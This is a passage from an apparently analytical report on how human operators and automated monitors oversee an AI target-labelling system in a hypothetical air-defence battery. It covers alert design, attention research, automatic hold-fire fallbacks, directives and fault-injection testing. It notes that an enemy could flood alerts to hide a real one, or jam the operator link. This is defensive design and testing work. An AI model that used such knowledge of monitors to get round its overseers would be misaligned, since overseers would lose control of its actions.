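Automatically suppressing repeated alerts can let an enemy influence which alerts the operator sees. If the software hides a type of alert after 20 repetitions, an enemy who discovers the rule can provoke 20 harmless alerts so that the next, genuine one stays hidden. Load-based routing has the same weakness if an enemy can create extra contacts or force a crew to manoeuvre. Conklin and colleagues exclude the volume of non-cyber alerts from their load rules partly because an adversary may influence it. But their description of the software lists "the alert volume itself" among the inputs, so a builder would have to choose which version to follow.

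For the battery, the software should never suppress an alert about a vital function just because it repeats. It can group repeated alerts, but it should keep checking each track and separate any whose deadline is close or whose evidence differs from the rest. The surge should also trigger a single, separate alert to both the operator and the commander, because a sudden run of similar anomalies may be the first sign of an attack. The commander can then assign more people or change how the battery operates. Any further suppression should require a person's approval and last for a fixed period, during which the console should show what it is leaving out.

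## Making an alert noticeable and understandable

An operator may not notice an alert on the console, such as a tone during an attack, or may notice it but not understand it, such as the code "E-14". An operator may also understand an alert and still not know what to do. For example, "The label on track 27 may be wrong" is clear, but the operator also needs to know that the battery is about to fire and that a veto would stop it.

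An operator who doesn't notice an alert and one who notices it but doesn't understand it both do nothing, so the two failures look the same from outside. They need largely different remedies, because a brighter light doesn't help an operator who can't interpret an alert code, and clearer wording helps only if the operator looks at the alert.

### What draws an operator's eyes

Psychologists who study cockpits have built a computer model of noticing called N-SEEV, after noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. It first estimates how strongly each part of a display attracts the eyes:

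attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a weight on each term. Salience depends mainly on contrast with the background, and a sudden change adds to it. Effort grows with the distance the eyes have to travel. Expectancy reflects how often something changes in that place, and value reflects how much the operator's task depends on it. The model moves a simulated eye around the display at two glances a second. The researchers then add an event and record how long the eye takes to land on it. If that takes more than 7.5 seconds, they count the event as missed.

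The hypothetical battery's operator mostly watches the aircraft tracks, which move constantly and matter a great deal. The operator doesn't expect an anomaly alert in a corner of the screen that has been blank for months, and looking there takes effort because it is far from the tracks. If the alert is red like the hostile tracks, it also has little contrast. Placing it beside the doubtful track removes most of the effort and puts it where the operator already expects changes.

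A rough calculation shows how far chance glances can be trusted. If every glance has the same chance *p* of landing on the alert, then

P(not noticed after *n* glances) = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The battery's typical operator notices an alert in 4 seconds, or eight glances. If half of all alerts take longer than that, *p* is about 8 per cent, and about 21 per cent of alerts take longer than 9 seconds. The time budget assumed that only 5 per cent would, which requires a *p* of about 15 per cent. An alert that depends on the operator glancing at it may therefore need to attract the eye nearly twice as strongly, or use a sound that works wherever the operator is looking.

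*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight simulator studies and found that pilots missed 32 per cent of unexpected events on average, such as an aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. Outside the window, they missed 50 per cent of first surprises but only 23 per cent of later ones. Inside the cockpit, which is more like a weapon console, they missed 41 per cent of first and later surprises alike. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden the effect of expectation. The cockpit result is still a reason not to assume that telling operators to expect anomalies will make them notice alerts.

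A compelling display can cause people to miss events elsewhere. Pilots who flew with a "highway in the sky", a picture of the flight path as a tunnel to steer through, missed 55 per cent of the most surprising events outside the window, compared with 33 per cent for pilots without it. A vivid display of approaching threats might hold a battery operator's attention in the same way.

The model predicted the miss rates in six conditions to within 14 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.73. That is only six data points, and the researchers had chosen the 7.5-second limit because it fitted the data. An earlier version did better on narrower tests. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report correlations of 0.85 for where pilots looked and above 0.95 for how quickly and accurately they noticed changes on an instrument. The model is probably more useful for comparing two console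 layouts than for predicting how many alerts a crew will miss on either.

Simulation can also show how extra work affects noticing. In one run, a simulated pilot who had to monitor a traffic display missed 52 per cent of surprising events outside, and 83 per cent when also dealing with an engine failure. These are predictions for a single pilot, and a second person would presumably catch some of what the first missed. But the predictions support a point that Steelman, McCarley and Wickens make in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*: guidance on visual warnings emphasises salience, yet a salient signal can still go unnoticed, because the task and the rest of the display affect how noticeable it is.

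### Changes that people do not see

People often fail to notice a large change in a scene if it happens while their attention is elsewhere. This is called change blindness. Naval command crews are especially prone to it because they search large displays, talk on the radio and work the controls all at once. DiVita and colleagues (2004) tested people on such a task in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*. The display held only eight objects of interest, many fewer than a real combat display can hold, but participants still often needed two or more attempts to pick out the one that had changed.

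People are more likely to miss a change when several happen at once. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* reports a test in which people watched a military map for icons that appeared or vanished. They detected 79.6 per cent of changes that happened alone and 69.3 per cent of those that happened with two others. When three changes happened together, they found all three only 37 per cent of the time. If the misses were independent, they would find all three about 33 per cent of the time (0.693³), so most of the loss comes from having three things to find.

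Participants were also better at seeing an icon appear than disappear, so an operator may well not notice if an aircraft's friendly IFF reply stops and its mark vanishes from the screen. The software should instead add a mark for the lost reply and keep it on the screen until the operator has dealt with it, since an operator looking at another track can easily miss a brief flash.

*Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks*, a paper on military command and control, warns that an enemy can also mislead operators about what to expect. For example, an aircraft that flies the same harmless route every day for a week might attract little attention when it turns. The paper suggests using a gentle flash to draw operators' eyes to unexpected changes.

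### Alarms that people do not hear

Audible alarms should help because operators don't have to be facing them, but people who are concentrating hard can still fail to hear them. Dehais and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*. Twenty-eight pilots each made two landings in a simulator, one in calm weather and one with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear, according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014).

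Every pilot noticed the alarm in calm weather. In windshear, 11 of the 28 (39 per cent) neither reported it nor reacted properly. Three of those 11 had flown the calm landing first, and the other eight were encountering the alarm for the first time. If half the pilots flew in each order, the failure rate in windshear was about 21 per cent for those who had encountered the alarm before and 57 per cent for those who had not. One earlier encounter seems to have helped a lot, but the groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

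Measurements of brain activity suggest that pilots miss some alarms without deciding to ignore them, so these pilots may not have heard the alarm and chosen to deal with the wind first. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* recorded pilots' brain activity as they responded to audio alarms while flying a real aircraft under high workload. When they missed an alarm, their brain waves lined up less consistently with the sound from 0.12 to 0.23 seconds after it began, which is probably too early for a deliberate decision to ignore it. This correlation does not show what caused the misses, but it makes it a poor assumption in an accident inquiry that the pilot must have heard the alarm.

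In *P300 event-related potential as an indicator of inattentional deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis and Scannella, 2015), participants missed more than 31 per cent of alarm tones when their task was demanding. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people did a simulated aviation task at three levels of mental load while listening for one, two or three different tones. The experiment built on earlier evidence that both a heavy load and a large number of different alerts can stop people reacting. A console that gives every subsystem its own sound may therefore be worse than one with two or three sounds that the crew knows well.

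For the battery, it seems safest to give the most urgent anomaly alert both a sound and a mark beside the track. A touch signal, such as a vibrating wristband, may also help when the operator's eyes and ears are busy, but the designer would have to check that the operator can distinguish the signal from the vibration of a generator or a missile launch.

### How strong a signal should be

The main objection to making every alert as loud and bright as possible is that a strong signal can startle operators and distract them from the problem it reports. *The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness*, a review, describes harsh alarms that raised pilots' stress, so they silenced the noise without thinking about what it meant. In the battery, an operator could lose several of the 15 seconds available for understanding and deciding just by looking for the button that stops the siren.

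The usual approach is to grade alerts by urgency, so that the operator hears the strongest one only when seconds matter. In 1991, Judy Edworthy and colleagues showed that listeners judge a warning sound more urgent when its pulses are faster and higher in pitch. Their study measured how urgent sounds seem, not whether operators make better decisions when alerts are graded. The case for grading rests more on experience, much of it from aviation.

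The Department of Defense's *Aircrew Station Alerting Systems* (MIL-STD-411F, 1997) sets three levels of alert for American military aircraft. The department validated the standard in August 2019. Here is how the levels might apply to the battery.

| Level | When it applies | Signal in the cockpit | Possible use in the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A hazard needs immediate action | Steady red light | The battery is about to fire on a doubtful label |
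| Caution | A danger needs attention, but not necessarily at once | Steady yellow light | The radar's calibration is drifting |
| Advisory | The crew should know about a condition | As few signals as possible | The second radar is off for repairs |

MIL-STD-411F limits the use of strong signals. The master caution light, which comes on with any individual caution, may flash only if the authority buying the aircraft approves, and it must be within a 30-degree cone in front of the crew member. The standard also requires the sound to stop within ten seconds if nobody has cancelled it. A slow operator in the battery takes 9 seconds to notice an alert, so ten seconds of sound would be only just enough.

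MIL-STD-411F specifies a master warning tone that rises from 700 to 1,700 hertz in 0.85 seconds, pauses for 0.12 seconds and repeats. It also sets a minimum text size of 20 minutes of arc at the crew member's eye, which means letters about 4 millimetres high at a viewing distance of 70 centimetres. It calls for holding back non-critical messages when workload is high or several things have failed. For the battery, the designer would have to class a doubtful label as critical, or the software might hold back the alert during an attack.

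Spoken warnings are only for situations that need immediate action, and they accompany a red light or another critical visual signal. Under MIL-STD-411F, they name the system first, then the subsystem or location, then the nature of the emergency. In the battery, that might be "Identification. Track two-seven. Friendly reply." The crew can silence a spoken warning, and a more urgent warning replaces it. Touch signals need the buyer's prior approval, and the device must always be in contact with the body.

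None of this was written with AI in mind. According to the standard's foreword, the last revision mainly brought the document into line with departmental policy, and the technical update came in the revision before it. An AI fault fits the three levels, because they depend on how soon the crew must act. But the levels don't show whether the danger is in the world or in the system. In the battery, a hostile aircraft and a doubtful label both call for immediate action, so both would be warnings, with the same red light and the same tone. A designer who follows the levels needs another way to distinguish anomaly alerts from threat alerts, such as a different shape around the track and a spoken message that starts with a different word.

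The standard also covers only aircrew stations in aircraft that the department acquires, so it does not apply to a ground battery. It allows new technology that demonstrably helps crews respond faster and act more effectively, which is a sensible test for any console.

The general standard for military equipment is the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), known as MIL-STD-1472H. The most relevant rule for a monitor, from the standard's 1999 edition, is that an alerting system must give users a better chance of detecting a condition than normal observation would. The FAA's *Alarms, audio, & voice* (2003), a chapter of the civil aviation authority's design standard, repeats this rule. Designers should check the wording in the 2020 edition, but the rule is worth applying to AI faults in any case. It is harder to satisfy than it looks. The drone pilots' alert that was prone to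 false alarms would have failed it, because busy pilots detected fewer failures with that alert than with none.

### Two crews with the right data in front of them

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The airliner had climbed steadily after take-off and Aegis had shown its altitude correctly, but crew members in the combat centre reported that it was descending towards them.

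The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The display contributed too, because it showed altitude as a number. An operator in the middle of a gun battle had to remember one reading and compare it with the next to see that the aircraft was climbing. A small upward arrow beside the track would have made the climb visible at a glance. The arrow might not have been enough, since people who expect an attack can explain it away too. But a second person could have seen the contradiction on the screen and pointed it out.

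In 2017, the helmsman of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* believed that the steering had failed, although the console showed which bridge station controlled it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, the crew meant to move only engine control to another station but moved steering control too. The ship was in a backup steering mode, which let one station take control unilaterally. The Cove notes that the board also found the design of the touch-screen controls made such errors more likely.

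A status indicator helps only if someone looks at it, and the helmsman had little reason to check which station had control. The system should have displayed a message at his wheel when control was transferred, such as "Steering is now at the other station". He would then have had an explanation for the unresponsive wheel before settling on a wrong explanation.

The *Vincennes* crew needed help understanding what a number meant, and the *John S. McCain* crew needed to know that something had changed. Neither crew needed more data. The battery's operator could have either problem. They may have the aircraft's height on the screen without noticing that it contradicts the label, or may believe the battery is waiting for consent when it is about to fire.

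### Two versions of the battery's alert

Suppose the AI labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and the aircraft's friendly IFF reply comes in 17 seconds later. The monitor raises an alert at once, and it reaches the console 1 second later, with 22 seconds left before launch.

The simplest alert, "TRACK ANOMALY", would leave the operator to find out which track it concerns, what is unusual about it and how much time is left. Worse, an operator under attack might mistake it for a threat alert.

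A fuller version answers those questions.

| What the operator needs | Text of the alert |
|---|---|
| What is wrong | TRACK 27: HOSTILE LABEL IN DOUBT. FRIENDLY IFF REPLY |
| What the system will do | BATTERY WILL FIRE |
| By when | LAST VETO IN 21 SECONDS |
| What the operator can do | PRESS VETO TO HOLD FIRE |

The countdown shows 21 seconds because the battery takes 1 second to cancel a launch. If it counted down to the launch, the operator might press the button too late.

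At about four words a second, a common speed for ordinary text, the fuller version's 22 words take 5.5 seconds to read, compared with half a second for "TRACK ANOMALY". A typical operator already needs all 22 seconds to notice the alert, decide, press the button and have the battery respond, so the fuller version must save at least 5 seconds elsewhere. It probably does if the operator would otherwise have to find the track and call up its IFF reply on another page. But an operator who reads every word and then checks the same facts again would be late.

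A shorter alert can provide most of the benefit. If the battery always fires unless someone vetoes, the alert can leave that out because a trained crew knows it. Only the track, the evidence and the time change from one alert to the next. "27 LABEL IN DOUBT. FRIENDLY REPLY. VETO 21 s" has nine words and takes a little over 2 seconds to read. If the battery can also run in a mode that waits for consent, the alert should still state what the system will do, because the operator may be mistaken about it. MIL-STD-411F also calls for concise messages that give the nature of the problem and the specific subsystem or location.

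At the hourly setting, nearly every alert is false, so the message has to include the evidence for the operator to judge. A friendly reply is fairly strong evidence, although an enemy might imitate one. The single word "VETO" would be the fastest message to read, and it would be reasonable if nearly every alert were true.

Some monitors can report only that a track's score is unusual, not what is wrong. Their alerts can still include a suggested action, for instance "27 LABEL IN DOUBT. CHECK HEIGHT AND IFF", which gives the operator two quick checks instead of an open-ended search.

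### Do confidence scores and explanations help?

A designer could also show how confident the AI is in each label, or why it chose that label. Gaube and colleagues suggest that communicating uncertainty and explaining outputs "may be prerequisites for effective oversight". They are right to hedge, because experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors have been disappointing.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published experiments in which people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and participants who saw them did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's confidence. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported a study in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical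 model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

A weapon operator could make the same mistake. "Labelled missile because it is fast and heading for the battery" would have been a convincing explanation of the Tornado's label, and every fact in it could have been true. The alert in the battery instead gives a reason to doubt the label. Neither experiment had a separate monitor that pointed out evidence against the AI's answer, so the results don't show whether such a reason would help. An alert like this seems more promising than an explanation of the label, because it draws attention to the one fact that the operator might otherwise overlook.

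A classifier can be 99 per cent confident in a wrong label. If the console shows "MISSILE 99%" beside "LABEL IN DOUBT", a hurried operator may well believe the number. When the monitor flags a label as doubtful, the console should therefore replace the percentage with the conflicting facts, such as "labelled missile, but in level flight".

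## What the system should do when there is too little time

A slow operator in the hypothetical battery needs 38 of the 40 seconds before launch, which leaves the monitor 2 seconds to detect a wrong label. At its hourly setting, the monitor takes 16 seconds on average, so the operator's veto would take effect 54 seconds after the error, or 14 seconds after launch. Better wording or a stronger signal might save a few seconds, but probably not all 14.

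The designer has five options.

| Option | When it suits | What it costs the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | The target can wait | An attacker gets 14 seconds closer |
| Detect the anomaly earlier | An earlier sign exists | Better sensors or a second classifier |
| Enter a safe state automatically | One action prevents the harm and does little damage when mistaken | The battery sometimes holds fire against a real attacker |
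| Restrict where the system may be used | Planners can predict who will be in the area | Less protection outside the limits |
| Accept the risk openly | Every alternative would cost more lives | Some friendly aircraft |

A 14-second delay would be just long enough if the monitor took its average time, and too short if it took longer. In that time, an aircraft closing at 250 metres per second would come 3.5 kilometres nearer, and a missile at 1,000 metres per second would cover 14 kilometres. Waiting makes more sense for a drone that has found a parked vehicle.

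Earlier detection works for a fault such as calibration drift, which can begin ten minutes before the wrong label. It helps little if the radar data are sound and the AI mislabels one aircraft. A restriction could let the battery fire without consent only in airspace that friendly pilots have orders to avoid. This protects them as long as they stay out, but a pilot with damaged navigation equipment may fly in by mistake.

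Accepting the risk openly requires someone to write down the expected losses. If the AI mislabels one friendly aircraft a month and the warning has a 43 per cent chance of being late or missed, the battery would shoot down about five friendly aircraft a year even with typical operators, and few commanders would sign off on that. Accepting the risk is defensible only if the AI mislabels friendly aircraft far less often, or if the other options would leave many more people exposed to attack.

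Automatic entry into a safe state has the best record of the five, although the record comes from aircraft rather than air defence.

### How an F-16 recovers without its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet then fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. A cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude" when the jet was just above 11,000 feet, and at around 8,000 it told him to pull up.

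The student could not respond to any of this. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An earlier warning would probably not have helped. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the jet would have taken about 15 seconds to fall from 17,000 feet to the ground, and most such blackouts can last far longer.

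Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of arrangement run time assurance. A monitor watches the aircraft and its main controller, whether human or machine, and a simple backup controller takes over when safety requires it. The monitor does not need information about how the main controller makes decisions, so it can also supervise an AI. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) makes the same point about complex flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller but cannot fully replace that confidence.

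The backup has to act while it can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. For an aircraft, the computer can repeatedly predict the path it would follow if the recovery began now, and start the recovery when that path is about to come too close to the ground. A simplified version of the calculation for a steady dive is

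height needed = roll time × descent rate + (*v*² ÷ *a*) × (1 − cos *θ*) + margin,

where *v* is the speed, *a* is the acceleration of the pull-up and *θ* is the angle of the dive. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, takes 1 second to roll level and pulls up at 50 metres per second squared. It loses 141 metres during the roll and 234 during the pull-up. With a margin of 50 metres, it has to start at 425. At twice the speed it would have to start at about 1,270 metres, so a warning at any fixed height would come too early in some dives or too late in others.

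Pilots sometimes dive on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would soon lose their trust. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) calls an intervention a nuisance if it is unnecessary, untimely or interruptive. To avoid such interventions, the recovery must use the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft allows, and its lowest point must just reach the edge of a keep-out zone above the ground. In the invented dive, the recovery would therefore start at 425 metres. A system that started a second earlier, at about 566 metres, would take over from a pilot who could still pull up unaided.

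Waiting that long leaves little room for error. If the response came half a second late, the diving aircraft would lose about 71 metres, more than its whole margin. The prediction therefore has to be accurate, and the backup has to respond every time.

Auto GCAS protects pilots who are distracted or overloaded as well as those who are unconscious, and the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives requirements for another collision-avoidance system. That system allows automatic recovery only when certified criteria are met, such as imminent impact and no response from the pilot, and certain pilot actions block the recovery. If a fault in the system could make it unsafe, it must enter a defined safe state, alert the crew and log the fault. A battery's monitor needs a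 similar rule, because a broken monitor that stays silent looks the same as a working one that has detected no problem.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also states that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. Unlike the saves, which are real events, the 98 per cent figure is a claim about what the system can do. The count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

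Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's tests before the system entered service covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent trials under realistic conditions, they would rule out a failure rate above about one in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. That is good evidence for a backup that acts only when a crash is otherwise likely.

### Letting the battery hold fire by itself

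Auto GCAS has an easier task than the battery's monitor because it can measure height and speed, and the pilot never wants to hit the ground. The battery has no instrument that measures whether an aircraft is friendly, so its monitor must infer this from how badly the track fits its label.

Even so, an automatic hold would give the monitor 39 seconds, compared with 17 with a typical operator and 2 with a slow one. Nobody has to notice an alert, understand it or press a button, so the only delay is the 1 second the battery needs to cancel the launch. The designer can let the monitor wait for stronger evidence, which reduces false alarms.

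These estimates for the invented battery use the same formula and assumptions as its alert thresholds.

| False alarms at the hold threshold | Average delay | Holds that come too late | Real attackers held by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | about 16 s | about 2% | about 1 in 90 |
| One a day | about 23 s | about 7% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| One a month | about 30 s | nearly 20% | about 1 in 66,000 |

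The figures in the last column are much lower than the number of false alarms might suggest, because a hold triggered by a false alarm does harm only if the battery is about to fire. With one false alarm an hour, the chance of one falling in a particular 39-second period is about 1 in 90. Jamming and unusual flying would probably make false alarms more common during an attack, so the real figures could be considerably worse. None of these settings helps with the 5 per cent of anomalies that the monitor misses.

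The daily setting looks like a reasonable compromise for automatic holds, since only about 7 per cent of them would come too late. It was far too slow for alerting an operator, because about 70 per cent of alerts came too late. The battery could alert the operator at the hourly threshold and hold fire at the daily one, about 7 seconds later on average. An attentive operator could then veto first, and the hold would protect the aircraft if the operator was slow.

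Automatic holding helps even when no typical operator could respond in time. With 20 seconds available, a hold at the hourly setting would come early enough in about two-thirds of cases.

### Ending the engagement or asking the operator

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do this, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The rule applies to the battery even if the battery is exempt from senior review.

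A battery about to shoot down a friendly jet may appear to be within all its limits, because the track is in the permitted area, the launch is on time and the label is on the list of permitted targets. Nobody intended to shoot down that jet, but the monitor's warning is the only grounds for stopping the launch. The designer should therefore treat strong evidence of a wrong label as a sign that the engagement may no longer match the commander's intentions.

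Asking the operator takes as long as any other alert, so the battery should hold fire while it waits for an answer. If the alert comes after 16 seconds, a typical operator's answer takes effect at 39 seconds. An operator who confirms that the aircraft is hostile can then still release the hold in time for the planned launch. A slow operator's answer takes effect at 54 seconds, which delays the launch by 14 seconds. This is the same delay as in the first option, but it applies only to doubtful tracks.

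If jamming cuts the link, the battery can't get a reply from its operator. The directive requires the operator's input before the weapon continues a doubtful engagement, so without a reply the weapon must end the engagement. The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so a designer can't dismiss them as bad luck.

An engagement that raises no doubt is harder to handle. The battery proceeds unless it receives a veto, so it cannot distinguish an operator who approves from a broken link. The console could send the launcher a signal every second, and missing signals would show that a veto could no longer get through. The rule about ending engagements does not clearly cover a broken link, because the engagement may still be within its limits. But the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by the operator's ability to intervene, and the operator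 cannot intervene when the link is broken.

If the battery always held fire after losing the link, an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link. A cable or a second radio route makes this harder, as does a second veto control beside the launcher if somebody is there to use it. Before the watch begins, the commander should decide what the battery will do if all of these fail, such as keep firing only at objects on a ballistic path towards the site.

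### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

Pulling up is right in nearly every dive that Auto GCAS interrupts. The term "safe state" can be misleading for a Patriot battery, because no state is safe against both friendly and hostile aircraft. Holding fire protects a friendly aircraft but exposes the site to a hostile one. If the object heading for the Patriot crew in March 2003 had really been an anti-radiation missile, an automatic hold might have killed them.

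Holding fire does less expected harm than firing when

P(label wrong) × harm of hitting a friendly aircraft > P(label right) × harm of failing to fire.

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally harmful, the battery should hold when the label is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly holding is four times as harmful, it should hold only when the label has more than an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. When most alerts are false, a label that triggers one has less than a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, which is another reason to set the hold threshold higher than the alert threshold.

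One option is to choose the fallback by mission phase. When a friendly patrol is returning and nobody has reported a missile launch, a doubtful label is more likely to be wrong and the battery should hold fire. During a missile attack, the same evidence might not be enough to justify holding fire. This approach fails if the software or the crew misjudges the phase, as the Patriot's planners did when they prepared for heavy missile attacks. It also gives no clear answer when a patrol returns during an attack.

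Designers can also limit the fallback to the affected track or function. If the label on track 27 is doubtful, the battery can stop engaging that track and keep defending the site against everything else. If the fault is in how the AI identifies aircraft, the battery could require an operator's consent to engage aircraft and still engage missiles automatically. But that would not have saved the Tornado, because the fault was in the function that decided what counted as a missile. Radar drift is a worse problem because it can put every track in doubt.

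Layered defences make a mistaken hold less harmful. If another battery or a short-range gun stops three out of four attackers that the first battery lets through, the expected harm of failing to fire falls to a quarter. In the example where failing to fire on an attacker was four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the battery could then hold fire at a 50 per cent probability that the aircraft is friendly, instead of 80. This works only if the second layer identifies targets independently, because a gun that received the same wrong label over a data link would shoot down the friendly aircraft that the battery had spared.

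How long the battery can safely hold fire also matters. Suppose it could still intercept an attacker if it launched 60 seconds after the AI labelled the track. It could hold fire on a doubtful track until then, just as Auto GCAS waits for the last moment when a recovery will work. A slow operator who answered at 54 seconds would still be in time. The battery would also gather more evidence while it waited, though it would probably lose the chance of a second shot.

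These measures don't resolve a small but serious group of cases. In the worst of them, a battery with no second layer of defense faces a fast object near friendly aircraft, and its crew must decide whether to fire before anyone can identify the object. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was close to this position, with about one minute to decide and poor communications. For such cases, the commander has to choose in advance whether the battery should risk shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting an attack through. The directive's standard of an acceptable level of unintended engagements isn't enough to determine which choice is right.

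### Whether judgement beforehand is enough

In that last group of cases, the operator is present but can't affect the result. Governments and campaigners disagree about whether armed forces should use a weapon at all in such cases.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. An operator who can only respond too late has no input into the shot, so the battery would seem to fit that definition even with people at its consoles. The organisations warn of unlawful killings and weaker accountability. An operator could hardly be blamed for a shootdown they had no time to prevent, and it may be unclear who else should be.

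The organisations want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, so a battery that intercepts missiles might remain lawful under strict conditions. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty at the Geneva conference in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, which suggests that a government at war will not necessarily oppose one.

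The opposing view is that people can exercise judgement before the weapon is switched on. For weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense has officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander who restricts the battery to certain targets in a certain area for a few hours has made a decision that covers every shot within those limits.

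One advantage of planning is that a planner may have hours to study flight schedules and consult lawyers, whereas a typical operator in the battery has 15 seconds to understand an alert and decide, possibly under fire. Supporters of planning can also point to the speed of attacks. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not provide them.

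A planner, however, judges a situation in general and can't judge the particular aircraft that later flies into it. The limits may also become outdated, so someone has to keep checking them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a congressional watchdog's survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample, but control in advance depends heavily on this kind of monitoring.

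Measuring whether operators can veto an action in time can settle part of the dispute. If they can't, the safety analysis should give the operator no credit for preventing that error, even if the operator is formally assigned to prevent it. The White House memorandum on military AI defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An automatic hold might meet that definition in cases where an operator would respond too late.

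Whether preset limits can replace the operator depends on how well planners know what will enter the area. They may know almost everything likely to fly over an empty stretch of sea during a two-hour period. But aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over Iraq in thirty days in 2003, so permission to fire within such limits would have relied on the Patriot distinguishing aircraft from missiles every time.

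## Testing whether operators respond in time

Testers can check whether operators stop wrong engagements in time by deliberately causing anomalies, which engineers call fault injection, and counting how often the operators prevent the harm. This measures the whole process, from the anomaly to the operator holding fire.

### Setting the pass mark

For the hypothetical battery, the criterion could read: "When the AI labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the battery holds fire before launch in at least 95 per cent of cases, shown with 95 per cent confidence." The confidence level means that a battery that holds fire in fewer than 95 per cent of such cases would pass the test no more than one time in 20.

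Every injected anomaly counts, including those the monitor misses.

The required success rate should depend on how much harm a failure does. If the AI mislabels one friendly aircraft a month, a battery that prevents 95 per cent of the resulting shootdowns will still shoot down a friendly aircraft about every 20 months. At 99 per cent, it will shoot one down about every eight years. A commander may well find one every 20 months unacceptable, even though 95 per cent sounds strict.

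An operator who vetoed every engagement would meet this criterion but leave the site undefended. The test therefore needs a second limit, on how often operators veto engagements of hostile aircraft. Some trials should include a false alarm about an aircraft that really is hostile. Gaube and colleagues set a similar standard for the most demanding form of oversight, in which people intervene when the AI is wrong and rely on it when it is right.

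### Running the trial

The trial is safest in a simulator that runs the battery's own software, or on a real battery with its launcher disconnected. Testers should not inject faults during a live watch, because the operator might veto the engagement of a real attacker or mistake a real anomaly for part of the test.

Testers should insert the fault where it would naturally arise, in the radar data or the AI's labels, so that the monitor has to detect it. Putting an alert straight on the screen is easier, but it tests only the operator. The fault must also be realistic. If testers change an ordinary airliner's label to "missile", the monitor will probably react at once, because the track looks nothing like a missile's. Real errors are more likely on tracks that are hard for the AI to classify.

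Recorded mistakes from exercises are the best source of faults, but there may be too few. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes two ways to generate more test cases by computer. One varies conditions such as weather, terrain, sensor noise and the speed of objects, and the other searches for places where a model's output changes rapidly. For the battery, such a search might find a combination of speed and heading at which the AI starts to label a friendly jet a missile, and testers could then use that track in a trial. Both methods need a realistic simulation, and a poor choice of conditions can bias the results.

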